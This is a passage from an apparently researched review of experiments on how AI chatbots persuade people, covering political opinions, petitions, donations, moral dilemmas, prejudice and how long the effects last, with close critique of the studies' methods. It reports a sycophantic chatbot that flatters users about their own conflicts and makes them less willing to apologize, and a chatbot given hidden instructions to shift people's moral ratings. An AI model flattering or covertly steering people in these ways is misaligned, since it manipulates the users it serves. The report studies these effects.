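Party loyalty could produce a similar pattern. Americans choose between two parties, and many strongly dislike the other one. Canadians have several parties to choose from, so they can warm to a rival leader without siding with a single opposing party. But Poland is also sharply divided, and opinions there moved about as far as in Canada, which makes this explanation less convincing. The gap between Harris and Trump may also exist because the models argued better for one side than for the other. Differences between countries are hard to explain because people can't be randomly assigned to countries, and the four experiments also differed in date and language. A better test of the first explanation would compare well-known and little-known candidates within one election.

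The effects on voting intention make the results harder to dismiss as movement on an abstract scale. But participants stated their intentions in a survey, minutes after hearing one side of the case, and in a real campaign the other side replies. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary by political scientists in *Science* on this work and the UK experiments, describes AI as effectively but "not extraordinarily" persuasive. That seems right for presidential candidates in the United States. The larger effects elsewhere suggest that AI would matter more in contests that get less attention, such as local elections and referendums on unfamiliar questions.

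### AI against expert human persuaders

Advertising and canvassing are imperfect yardsticks because the studies involved different people, issues and surveys. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by testing human persuaders and AI in the same experiments. Participants from Prolific exchanged typed messages with either a person or one of several leading language models, without being told which. The partner argued for one of ten UK policy positions. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

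The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. Before the first experiment, they ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete with the AI. They recruited another 132 ordinary Prolific workers for the experiment as a baseline. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions they expected to argue best, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The best performers could win £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative to the AI.

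After the debaters lost, 43 of them came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practice against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. In a third experiment, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
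|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI beat every group. Before coaching, it led the debaters by 4.6 points based on its average across all three experiments, and by 6.0 points based on its results in the debaters' own experiment. The second figure is better because it compares conversations from the same experiment, as does the AI's 4.1-point lead over coached debaters. Coaching therefore appears to have narrowed the gap from 6.0 to 4.1 points, but the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

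Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans. The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

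Politeness probably doesn't explain why the AI was more persuasive, because both the AI and the human partners were plainly trying to persuade. Dropout is more of a concern, since fewer people left the AI conversations than the human ones in the first two experiments. The researchers calculated how much this could have distorted the result in the worst case, and the AI was still more persuasive.

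Even ordinary workers with no training or preparation moved opinion by 4.7 points in a typed chat with a stranger. That is about four times the effect of a campaign advertisement and more than a third of the AI's effect. A good part of the large effects in AI experiments must therefore come from the setting, in which people are paid to spend a quarter of an hour on one side of an issue and then rate it straight away. The AI's own contribution is better measured by its lead over people in the same setting, which was four to eight points.

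The setting also favored the AI in some ways. Debaters and canvassers mostly work by speaking, but here they had to type. They could not paste in prepared text or begin a reply while waiting for the other person to finish. When the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The conversations were also between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more persuasive with someone who already knows and trusts them. The finding is therefore that AI persuades better than people in written conversations between strangers, mainly because it can write so much so fast, which is a narrower claim than superhuman persuasion in general. Campaigns already use written conversation. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, American campaigns were experimenting before the 2026 midterms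 with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured political action directly in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. They randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A language model then tried to persuade the person to sign, in a conversation that lasted seven minutes on average. The researchers counted only people who went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organization behind the petition, and signed.

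In the first experiment, the conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control conversation. In the second, which used a new set of persuasion strategies, the increase was 19.7 points, so about one person in five signed who otherwise would not have. The effects on donations were smaller. Participants in the first experiment gave an extra eight pence, about 5% of their bonus payment, to the organization behind the petition.

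The AI changed people's actions much more than their opinions. In the second experiment, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 SD. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

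Those correlations are weak evidence on their own. With 15 and 8 data points, the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a true correlation of 0.5 in both experiments. The eight strategies also produced fairly similar gains in signatures, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any correlation harder to detect. And because the correlations compare versions of the AI rather than individuals, they don't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

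In the earlier UK experiments on opinion, instructing the model to supply information about the issue worked best. In the first petition experiment, this strategy raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but gained about as many signatures as they did. In the second, it gained the fewest signatures of all eight strategies. Helping people plan when and how they would act gained more, as did asking for a small commitment before a larger one. The most effective version let the model combine all the strategies freely.

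A further analysis suggests why the effects on opinion and action differed. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing was concentrated among people who had. Political scientists distinguish between persuasion, which changes what someone wants, and mobilization, which gets people to act on what they already want. Someone who has always favored nuclear disarmament can hardly move up the opinion scale but can easily sign a petition for it. The seven-minute conversation seems mostly to have prompted such people to act. This analysis was exploratory and not planned in advance, but it fits the rest of the results. Experiments that measure only opinions can therefore miss a large part of what a campaign would use AI for.

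In the last experiment with expert persuaders, the same group set Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from the UK fundraising firm to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had collected more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Applying what they had learned, the researchers this time told the model to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, instead of arguing about the issue in general. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give away.

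People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The 14.7 pence difference came mostly from larger gifts, though the AI also got more people to give. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the control group had only 341 people and the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference between the AI and the canvassers doesn't depend on the control group and is much more certain, with a confidence interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

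A donation or a signature is better evidence than a rating because the person has to give something up, but participants here gave up little. The pound was a bonus they had just received, and they were still in a paid study when they gave it away. None of these experiments showed that a chatbot can get people to make a large or regular donation from their own income, or to vote.

### Persuasion by telephone

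All of these experiments used typed conversations. Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and colleagues had an AI telephone people instead. They recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 and measured their views on government spending on national defense and on aid to the poor. They then randomly assigned each person one of the two subjects and an AI caller with a male or female voice (Dolan, 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*).

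Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, describes calls of two to three minutes in which GPT-4o, using one of 14 synthetic voices, asked about a person's position and then gave several arguments for the opposite one. The researchers told participants beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. On average, participants' views moved toward the position the AI argued for. Because the AI always argued against the person's starting position, a simple before-and-after comparison would include some regression to the mean.

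The researchers mainly wanted to know why earlier studies had often found women less persuasive than men in politics. Listeners might react to a woman's voice, or to differences in how men and women argue. With an AI, the researchers could change the voice and keep the instructions for arguing the same. Whether the voice was male or female made no overall difference. Participants' opinions moved further on defense than on aid to the poor, and women's opinions tended to move further than men's. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' summary of the study, also reports that female voices were less persuasive when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes, while male voices were not. That result comes from comparing smaller groups within the sample and needs to be replicated.

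The experiment had no human callers, so it doesn't show whether AI would also beat people over the telephone. The AI's lead may be smaller there than in writing, because in the typed experiments its lead over coached debaters depended on delivering hundreds of words in a second, which a voice can't do.

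## Moral judgments: smaller studies, less certain results

A chatbot can offer facts in an argument about a conspiracy theory or a policy, but it is less clear what it could offer someone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to save five. About a dozen experiments have looked at moral judgments and prejudice. Most are far smaller than the political experiments, and few include a follow-up.

### How researchers measure a moral judgment

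In the simplest measure, participants read about an act, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and rate how immoral it is, often from 1 to 9. The rating shows how immoral a person thinks that one act is, but not their reasons.

Researchers use moral dilemmas to try to learn why people judge an act right or wrong. In the "switch" version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "footbridge" or "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept the first sacrifice and reject the second. A *utilitarian* judges acts by their outcomes, so five lives outweigh one in both versions. On a *deontological* view, some acts, such as using a person as a barrier, are wrong even when they do more good than harm.

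One dilemma can't separate these two leanings, because a person who would push the man may care a great deal about the five or may just not mind killing very much. In 2013, the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski addressed this with a method called *process dissociation*, which uses two sets of dilemmas. In the first, causing harm produces the better outcome, as on the footbridge, so the two leanings conflict. In the second, a similar harm achieves little, as when pushing the man would only save an empty trolley from a dent, so both leanings count against it.

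The method assumes that a person goes by outcomes with probability U. When outcomes don't settle the answer, the person follows the rule against harm with probability D, and otherwise accepts the harm. That gives two equations:

share of harms rejected when harm achieves little = U + (1 − U) × D

share of harms rejected when harm saves lives = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second from the first gives U, and dividing the second by (1 − U) gives D. Two invented people who each judge ten dilemmas of both kinds show why this helps:

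| | Rejects harm that achieves little | Rejects harm that saves lives | U (outcomes) | D (rules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.50 |

Ana and Ben accept the same number of life-saving harms, but Ben accepts pointless harms as often as life-saving ones. Outcomes therefore make no difference to his answers, and he is also less committed than Ana to the rule against harm. Counting only the life-saving harms they accept would make them look equally utilitarian.

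### Advice on the trolley problem

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran the earliest experiment in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reported it in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). They first asked ChatGPT several times, in different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed each American participant one of these answers before asking for the participant's own judgment on a trolley dilemma. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

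The advice changed judgments in both dilemmas, but more in the footbridge dilemma. A follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), reports that 63% of participants thought it right to push the man when ChatGPT advised pushing him, compared with 25% when it advised against it. With the "moral advisor", the figures were 72% and 17%. Most participants (80%) said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made also leaned toward the advice they had read, so they seem to have underestimated its influence.

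These figures cover only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers had planned this exclusion in advance, but it may still inflate the effect, because people who take in a piece of advice are also more likely to act on it. Participants gave no judgment before reading the advice, so the experiment can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

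The 2025 paper reports a second experiment, with 1,269 people, that tested whether ChatGPT's arguments explained its influence. Half the participants read the advice with its reasons and half read only the recommendation. With reasons, 70% endorsed pushing when ChatGPT advised it and 27% when it advised against. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. The reasons made no detectable difference. Conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, did not detectably change when the AI offered no evidence. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a dilemma is unpleasant to decide and any advice offers a way to avoid deciding. If so, the large percentages are weak evidence of persuasion, since people who adopt a recommendation for that reason may not have changed their views.

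The footbridge result did not replicate in Japan. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, repeated the experiment there with about 110 people per condition and added a group that got no advice. Advice shifted judgments in the switch dilemma but had no detectable effect in the footbridge dilemma. A gap as large as the American one, between 63% and 25%, would very probably have shown up in a sample of that size. The no-advice group was a separate, earlier sample, but this doesn't affect the comparison between people advised to push and people advised not to. Ikeda's explanation is that judgments driven by strong negative emotion resist advice. That would fit the Japanese results but not the American ones, where advice shifted judgments more in the more emotional dilemma.

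In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had 56 students and 74 adults aged 65 or over judge the switch and footbridge dilemmas on a six-point scale in their laboratory in Kobe. Participants then read an argument ChatGPT had written against their answer. On the switch dilemma 32% reversed their judgment, and on the footbridge dilemma 37% did. People who had been less confident or had found the question harder reversed more often, while general trust in AI made no difference. On the footbridge dilemma, older adults with lower scores on an intelligence test were more likely to reverse their judgment.

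Nobody in this study judged the dilemmas twice without reading a counterargument, so it is unclear how many participants would have switched anyway. The six-point scale has no midpoint, and a step from 3 to 4 counts as a reversal. Since unsure people tend to answer near the middle, some of the link between low confidence and reversal may come from the scale itself.

### Judging one's own conduct

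Many people ask a chatbot about everyday moral questions, such as whether they treated a friend badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied such judgments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users and flatter them. In the main experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. The researchers set the AI either to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, or not to.

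People who had talked with the flattering version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right. They were also half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They judged the flattering AI's answers better and trusted it more. The AI produced this difference just by siding with the person, without having to argue for a position.

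The experiment compared two chatbots, so part of the gap may come from the less flattering one making people doubt themselves. Nobody heard the other party's side, so it is also unclear which group judged their own conflict more accurately. The researchers' other experiment provides firmer evidence on that point, because its 804 participants read invented conflicts based on posts to an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants who saw a flattering reply rated the writer about two points more in the right than those who saw a critical one. Neither experiment measured whether the judgments lasted.

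### Pushing ratings up or down

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), makes the boldest claim about lasting change, based on 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight mildly objectionable acts from 1 ("not immoral at all") to 9 ("extremely immoral"). The acts included a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler and a father requiring his son to become a pilot. After each rating, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot built on Doubao, a ByteDance model. They spoke, and the chatbot answered in text. Four conversations were about the act just rated, and four were about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. Participants rated the act again after each conversation, and 47 of them rated all eight acts once more two weeks later.

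In the conversations about the acts, the chatbot had hidden instructions. If the person's first rating was above 5, it tried to make the act seem less wrong, and if the rating was below 5, it tried to make the act seem worse. For a rating of exactly 5 it picked a direction at random. Average ratings moved as follows:

| | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued that the act was worse (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
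| Chatbot argued that the act was less bad (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed moral values in both directions and that the effect grew stronger over two weeks. The design makes the second claim hard to support, because the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would move their ratings the same way. Starting ratings averaged about 6. If two ratings of the same act, two weeks apart, correlate at 0.6, then without a chatbot, ratings that began at 7.5 would fall to about 6.9 and ratings that began at 3.2 would rise to about 4.3. The actual ratings after two weeks were 6.8 and 4.7.

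The steady average in the neutral condition does not rule this out, because that condition mixes high first ratings, which tend to fall, with low ones, which tend to rise, and the two roughly cancel out. The overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness. It divides each change by the first rating, and in the persuasive condition it counts any move toward the middle as positive. A fall from 8 to 7 therefore scores +0.125 after a persuasive conversation but −0.125 after a neutral one.

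Teng and colleagues answer the objection in their supplement by splitting the neutral condition into acts rated above 5 and acts rated below 5. Ratings did not change detectably in either set over a five-minute conversation, but they did for acts the chatbot had argued about. This is reasonable evidence for an immediate effect, although the result for the push toward leniency is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

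Over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell significantly, while those the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. The gap between them therefore shrank, so on this evidence the push toward leniency faded, although the researchers take the same pattern as proof that the persuasion lasted. We don't know how much of the effect survived, because the researchers report no test comparing the change from first rating to follow-up with the change in the matched neutral ratings. The push toward higher ratings may have lasted better, since it started out larger, but that comparison involves only about 20 people.

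The effect sizes also make the changes sound bigger than they are. The fall from 7.48 to 6.98 is half a point on a nine-point scale, or about 6% of the scale. Dividing it by the standard deviation of the starting ratings, 0.69, gives 0.73, and the paper reports 0.83, which psychologists call large. The standard deviation is that small because each person's figure is an average over several acts and because this condition included only people's high ratings. When a separate group rated the same eight acts in a pilot test, individual ratings had standard deviations between 2.0 and 2.8. Dividing half a point by those gives an effect of about 0.2.

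Participants also rated how severely the offender should be punished. Two weeks later, the overall punishment index no longer differed between the persuasive and neutral conditions. Someone who had come to see an act as more serious would presumably want a harsher penalty, but the only sign of this was a rise at follow-up among people the chatbot had pushed to be stricter. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality and that punishment is a separate kind of judgment.

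The researchers also say participants were unaware of being influenced. They infer this because people found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likable and convincing. This is a weak test, since a person can notice that a chatbot is steering the conversation and still like it as much as a neutral one that chats about cats.

### Arguing from rules or from outcomes

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the regression problem by assigning the direction of persuasion at random. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules and one that reasoned from outcomes. The 124 participants first worked alone, judging the 20 dilemmas of the process dissociation method. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, for two or three exchanges on average, and judged it again. Two weeks after that,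 they judged all 20 again without AI.

The researchers report the two leanings as standardized scores, in which one unit is about one standard deviation:

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning toward rules, after the rule-based model | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Leaning toward rules, after the outcome-based model | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Leaning toward outcomes, after the rule-based model | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
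| Leaning toward outcomes, after the outcome-based model | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model strengthened the leaning it argued from and barely changed the other. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 in their leaning toward rules and by 0.94 in their leaning toward outcomes. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.52 and 0.77, so 58% and 82% remained. This is much better evidence of a lasting effect than the Hong Kong study's, because regression to the mean would affect both groups equally.

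Lyu and colleagues also report that the leaning toward rules faded while the leaning toward outcomes held steady, but their data give little support for a difference. The rules score fell by 0.23 after the conversations and the outcomes score by 0.16, though only the first fall was statistically significant. The 95% intervals for the retained share are roughly 24% to 91% for rules and 46% to 117% for outcomes, using the formula given earlier for its error and assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors.

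Everyone in this first study talked with a persuasive model, so the gaps show how far apart two opposed models can push people, not how far either one moves them from where they would otherwise have been. A second study, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas without AI. Compared with that group, the rule-based model raised the leaning toward rules by 0.63. It also lowered the leaning toward outcomes by 0.60, an effect not detected in the first study. The outcome-based model raised the leaning toward outcomes by 0.61. The second study had no follow-up, so nobody has measured the lasting effect of either model against a control group.

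The more serious limitation is that participants discussed the same dilemmas that the researchers then tested them on. The scores are meant to measure a person's general leanings, but they would be the same whether participants had adopted a principle or only picked up 20 separate answers. After talking to the rule-based model, someone who took on the verdict its principle implies for each case, but not the principle itself, would reject all 20 harms and score D = 1 and U = 0. After the outcome-based model, the same person would accept every harm that saves lives and reject the rest, which gives U = 1. D can't be calculated in that case because the formula divides by zero, and the researchers had to exclude one such participant from the first study and four from the second.

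Lyu and colleagues argue that two weeks is long enough to limit the role of memory, and that effects lasting that long show "deep internalization". People may well forget the exact words of a conversation in that time. But it is much easier to remember deciding against pushing the man, and a wish to be consistent would then lead people to give the same answer again.

### From single cases to general values

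A better test would use dilemmas that participants had not discussed with the model. The 2024 conspiracy study similarly measured belief in theories the conversation had not covered, and found a small spillover. If people who discussed ten cases with a rule-based model also became stricter on ten new ones, the model would have changed how they judge, not just what they think of particular cases. Researchers could also ask people which principles they hold, or have them explain their reasons to someone who disagrees.

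The closest attempt is in the second study by Lyu and colleagues. After the dilemmas, participants rated how far they agreed with 11 proposed policies, none of which the AI had discussed, and how likely they were to vote for them. The policies included legal abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership, the death penalty and torture of terrorists. The researchers report that the rule-based model strengthened people's leaning toward rules and thereby lowered their agreement with 10 of the 11 policies and their willingness to vote for all 11. The outcome-based model had no such effect on any policy. They suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules would rather keep things as they are than endorse a change that might be wrong.

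These are *indirect effects*, each calculated by multiplying two numbers. The first is how much the model raised the leaning toward rules, which random assignment measures well. The second is how strongly that leaning correlates with opposition to the policy, and random assignment doesn't show whether the leaning causes the opposition. For abortion, the indirect effect was −0.52 on a seven-point scale. Since the model raised the leaning by 0.63, each unit of the leaning must go with about 0.8 points less support for legal abortion. But religious people, for instance, may already have been more likely both to reject harm in a dilemma and to oppose abortion before they talked to any chatbot. The calculation assumes that when the AI shifts the leaning, policy views change as much as the existing correlation predicts. A negative indirect effect also doesn't establish that people who talked with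 the rule-based model ended up less favorable to the policies than the control group, which is the simpler and more important comparison.

A short exchange with an AI can change what people say about a particular moral case, and after discussing 20 cases, people still gave noticeably different answers to the same cases two weeks later. Experiments so far have not tested whether people's values changed in a way that would affect how they judge new situations or how they act. This question may matter more if chatbots share a moral leaning. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* presents evidence that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

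### Prejudice toward groups

Larger experiments have measured warmth toward a group of people, which is a more general attitude than a verdict on one case. Most of them adapt deep canvassing, the kind of doorstep conversation that Broockman and Kalla tested in Miami.

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 Americans in November 2024 either to a conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. Participants had first filled in a questionnaire on how much weight they give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The model received the answers and had instructions to appeal to whichever of these each person valued most. In practice it leaned on fairness in about nine conversations out of ten, whatever the person's priorities. The researchers surveyed people right after the roughly six exchanges and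 again a week later. Their most fully adjusted estimates, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Outcome | Right after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward transgender people (0–100) | 3.9 (2.4 to 5.5) | 1.7 (−0.7 to 4.7) |
| Agreement with statements on rights (SD) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) |
| Intention to act, for example by signing a petition (SD) | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.08 to 0.17) |

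Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the gains largely faded within a week. That seems right for people's intentions, but the estimate for their agreement with statements on rights did not shrink. It only became less certain, because more than half the participants did not return. The second column covers only the 1,155 people who did, so readers can't use the two columns to calculate what share of the gains lasted.

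In the first survey, 12.2% of people assigned to the conversation dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the control group. People hostile to transgender rights seem more likely than most to quit a chat that promotes those rights. When the researchers made worst-case assumptions about who had left, only the immediate effect on intentions stayed above zero. The control group also had no conversation, not even one on another subject.

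Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*. Their social media chatbot chose its replies from prepared messages based on scripts from the original canvassing. The statistically adjusted results showed that it reduced prejudice against transgender people, but many more people dropped out of one group than the other, and the range of effects compatible with that dropout includes zero.

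The most convincing evidence of a lasting change in prejudice comes from a working paper by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. They randomly assigned 1,108 Americans to a conversation about immigration or a similarly structured one about smartphones. Right afterwards, prejudice fell by 0.12 SD and support for policies favorable to immigrants rose by 0.14 SD. Five weeks later, around the 2024 presidential election, prejudice was still 2.6 points lower on a 0–100 scale than in the control group. This effect is small, but about the same size as those in the large trials with human canvassers.

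In the transcripts, attitudes changed most when the AI asked about the person's own experience of immigration, the person said they had none, and the AI then told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict any change, which suggests that facts were not what persuaded people. The researchers did not randomly assign people to these kinds of conversation, and people who answer a personal question openly may be easier to persuade anyway. But the finding agrees with Kalla and Broockman's doorstep experiment on immigration, which randomized the exchange of stories.

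## How much of the effect is left after weeks and months

The better-supported canvassing trials found an effect of about two points that lasted for months. A conversation with a language model moves opinion several times as far within minutes, but most experiments measure only this immediate effect. In the few that included a later follow-up, conducted between ten days and ten months afterward, the share of the effect that remained ranged from nearly all of it to almost nothing.

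In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, mentioned earlier, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues re-surveyed believers about five weeks after a debunking conversation and estimated that roughly half the effect was left. The table compares their result with those of the other follow-ups. Effects are in points on a 0–100 scale unless the table gives another unit, and dropout is the share of participants missing from the follow-up.

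| Study | Subject | Delay | Immediate effect | Remaining effect | Retained share | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Participant's own conspiracy theory | 10 days and 2 months | 16.8 | No detectable fading | Close to 100% | 14% |
| Rabb and colleagues | Antisemitic conspiracy theories | 5 weeks | 13.1 | About 6.4 | 49% | 27% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK policies | 1 month | About 9 | About 3 to 4 | 36% to 42% | |
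| Lin and colleagues | Candidates | Over a month | | | About a third | |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI | UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% | 31% |
| The same: human persuaders | UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% | 31% |
| The same: AI | Donations | 4.5 months | 21.3 pence | Not detectable | | |
| The same: canvassers | Donations | 4.5 months | 6.6 pence | Not detectable | | |
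| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 0.168 SD | 0.101 SD | 60% | 43% |

For the antisemitic theories and the 2025 policy experiment, the remaining effect is the immediate effect multiplied by the retained share. The 36% and 42% figures come from two sets of conversations with GPT-4o.

### Conspiracy beliefs after ten days to two months

Costello and colleagues re-surveyed the participants in their first experiment twice. Average belief had changed by 0.6 points from the end of the conversation after ten days, and by 0.03 points after two months. The confidence interval at two months includes a rebound of up to about 2.3 points, or one-seventh of the original fall. When the researchers assumed that the missing 14% of participants had all returned to their original belief, the estimated reduction was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9).

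The spillover onto other theories also lasted. At two months, participants in the persuasive group still rated the listed theories they had believed at the start 5.3 points lower than the control group did, compared with about 6 points lower right after the conversation.

These are the original estimates. The September 2026 correction keeps the original rules for which participants count in the follow-up and does not change the conclusion. But only the first experiment had a follow-up, so the claim that nothing faded is based on one sample of fewer than 800 people.

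Rabb and colleagues found more fading. Among people who had the debunking conversation, average belief fell from 82.3 to 67.4, and five weeks later it was 70.3. The group had kept 80% of its initial fall, but the researchers estimated that 49% of the effect remained, because belief in the control group had also fallen in the meantime. Participants had to endorse a theory to enter the study, so regression to the mean was likely. Some of the debunking group's remaining 12-point fall would therefore have happened without the conversation, five or six points of it if the 49% estimate is right.

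The 49% doesn't come from comparing the two groups at follow-up. Rabb and colleagues borrowed a method from Lin and colleagues, which uses each person's immediate change to predict the same person's change weeks later, holding the starting rating constant. A coefficient of 1 is supposed to mean that the change lasted completely, and 0 that it vanished. This is more precise than comparing groups, because people who never moved add less noise. But ordinary variation in people's ratings distorts it. Suppose, as in the worked example at the start of this report, that ratings correlate at 0.8 when taken minutes apart and at 0.6 when taken a month apart. In a group that nobody had tried to persuade, the coefficient would then be

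(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.33

even though there was no effect to retain. The reason is that a second rating carries some extra information about a person's usual opinion, which shows up again a month later. In a real experiment the coefficient would fall somewhere between this 0.33 and the true retained share.

On these assumptions, slightly more than 49% of the effect on antisemitic beliefs lasted. Rabb and colleagues afterwards added a direct comparison of the groups, which also found a significant difference at follow-up. The evidence is weaker for attitudes toward Jews. Among people who started out unfavorable, the borrowed method estimated that 53% of the effect lasted, but the direct comparison found no significant difference.

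Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect on opinions of candidates remained, but this figure needs the same caution. Opinions of presidential candidates are much more stable than the correlations assumed here imply, and when ratings are very stable, the distortion pulls the coefficient toward one-half. The true share could therefore be lower than a third.

### Ten months after a conversation about policy

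Earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion had stopped at two months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted everyone who had taken part in their contests between AI and expert human persuaders, including the control group. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on policy, 2,782 rated the same statements again. The typical delay was ten months in the experiments with debaters or online workers and five months in the experiment with professional canvassers.

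By the follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). Both comparisons use only the conversations in the follow-up. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans' (0.5 to 2.4).

The AI may have been ahead after ten months only because its immediate effect was larger, so the data don't show that AI changes minds more durably than people do. Dividing the interval for the human persuaders by their immediate effect gives a retained share of between less than zero and 26%, which includes the AI's 14%. If both had kept 14%, the AI's original lead of 5.6 points would have shrunk to 0.8, which is also within the measured range.

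Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the speed of the AI's replies made its effect on opinions fade faster, though they had some reason to expect this. The AI's long messages arrived almost instantly, which may have left people less time to think of objections, and earlier research in psychology suggests that opinions fade faster when people have thought less about the arguments.

The re-survey was not part of the preregistered plan, and nearly a third of the participants didn't return. People who had talked with the AI or with a human returned at similar rates, and the AI's lead over humans held when the researchers reweighted the data and allowed for selective dropout. Those checks mainly support that lead. The 1.9-point estimate depends on a comparison with the much smaller control group, so its interval is wider than the one around the lead.

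After five to ten months, the effect of an AI conversation was 1.9 points. This is about the size of the canvassing benchmark, although the conversation had at first looked several times as powerful as canvassing. It is also somewhat larger than the effect of a campaign advertisement measured within minutes.

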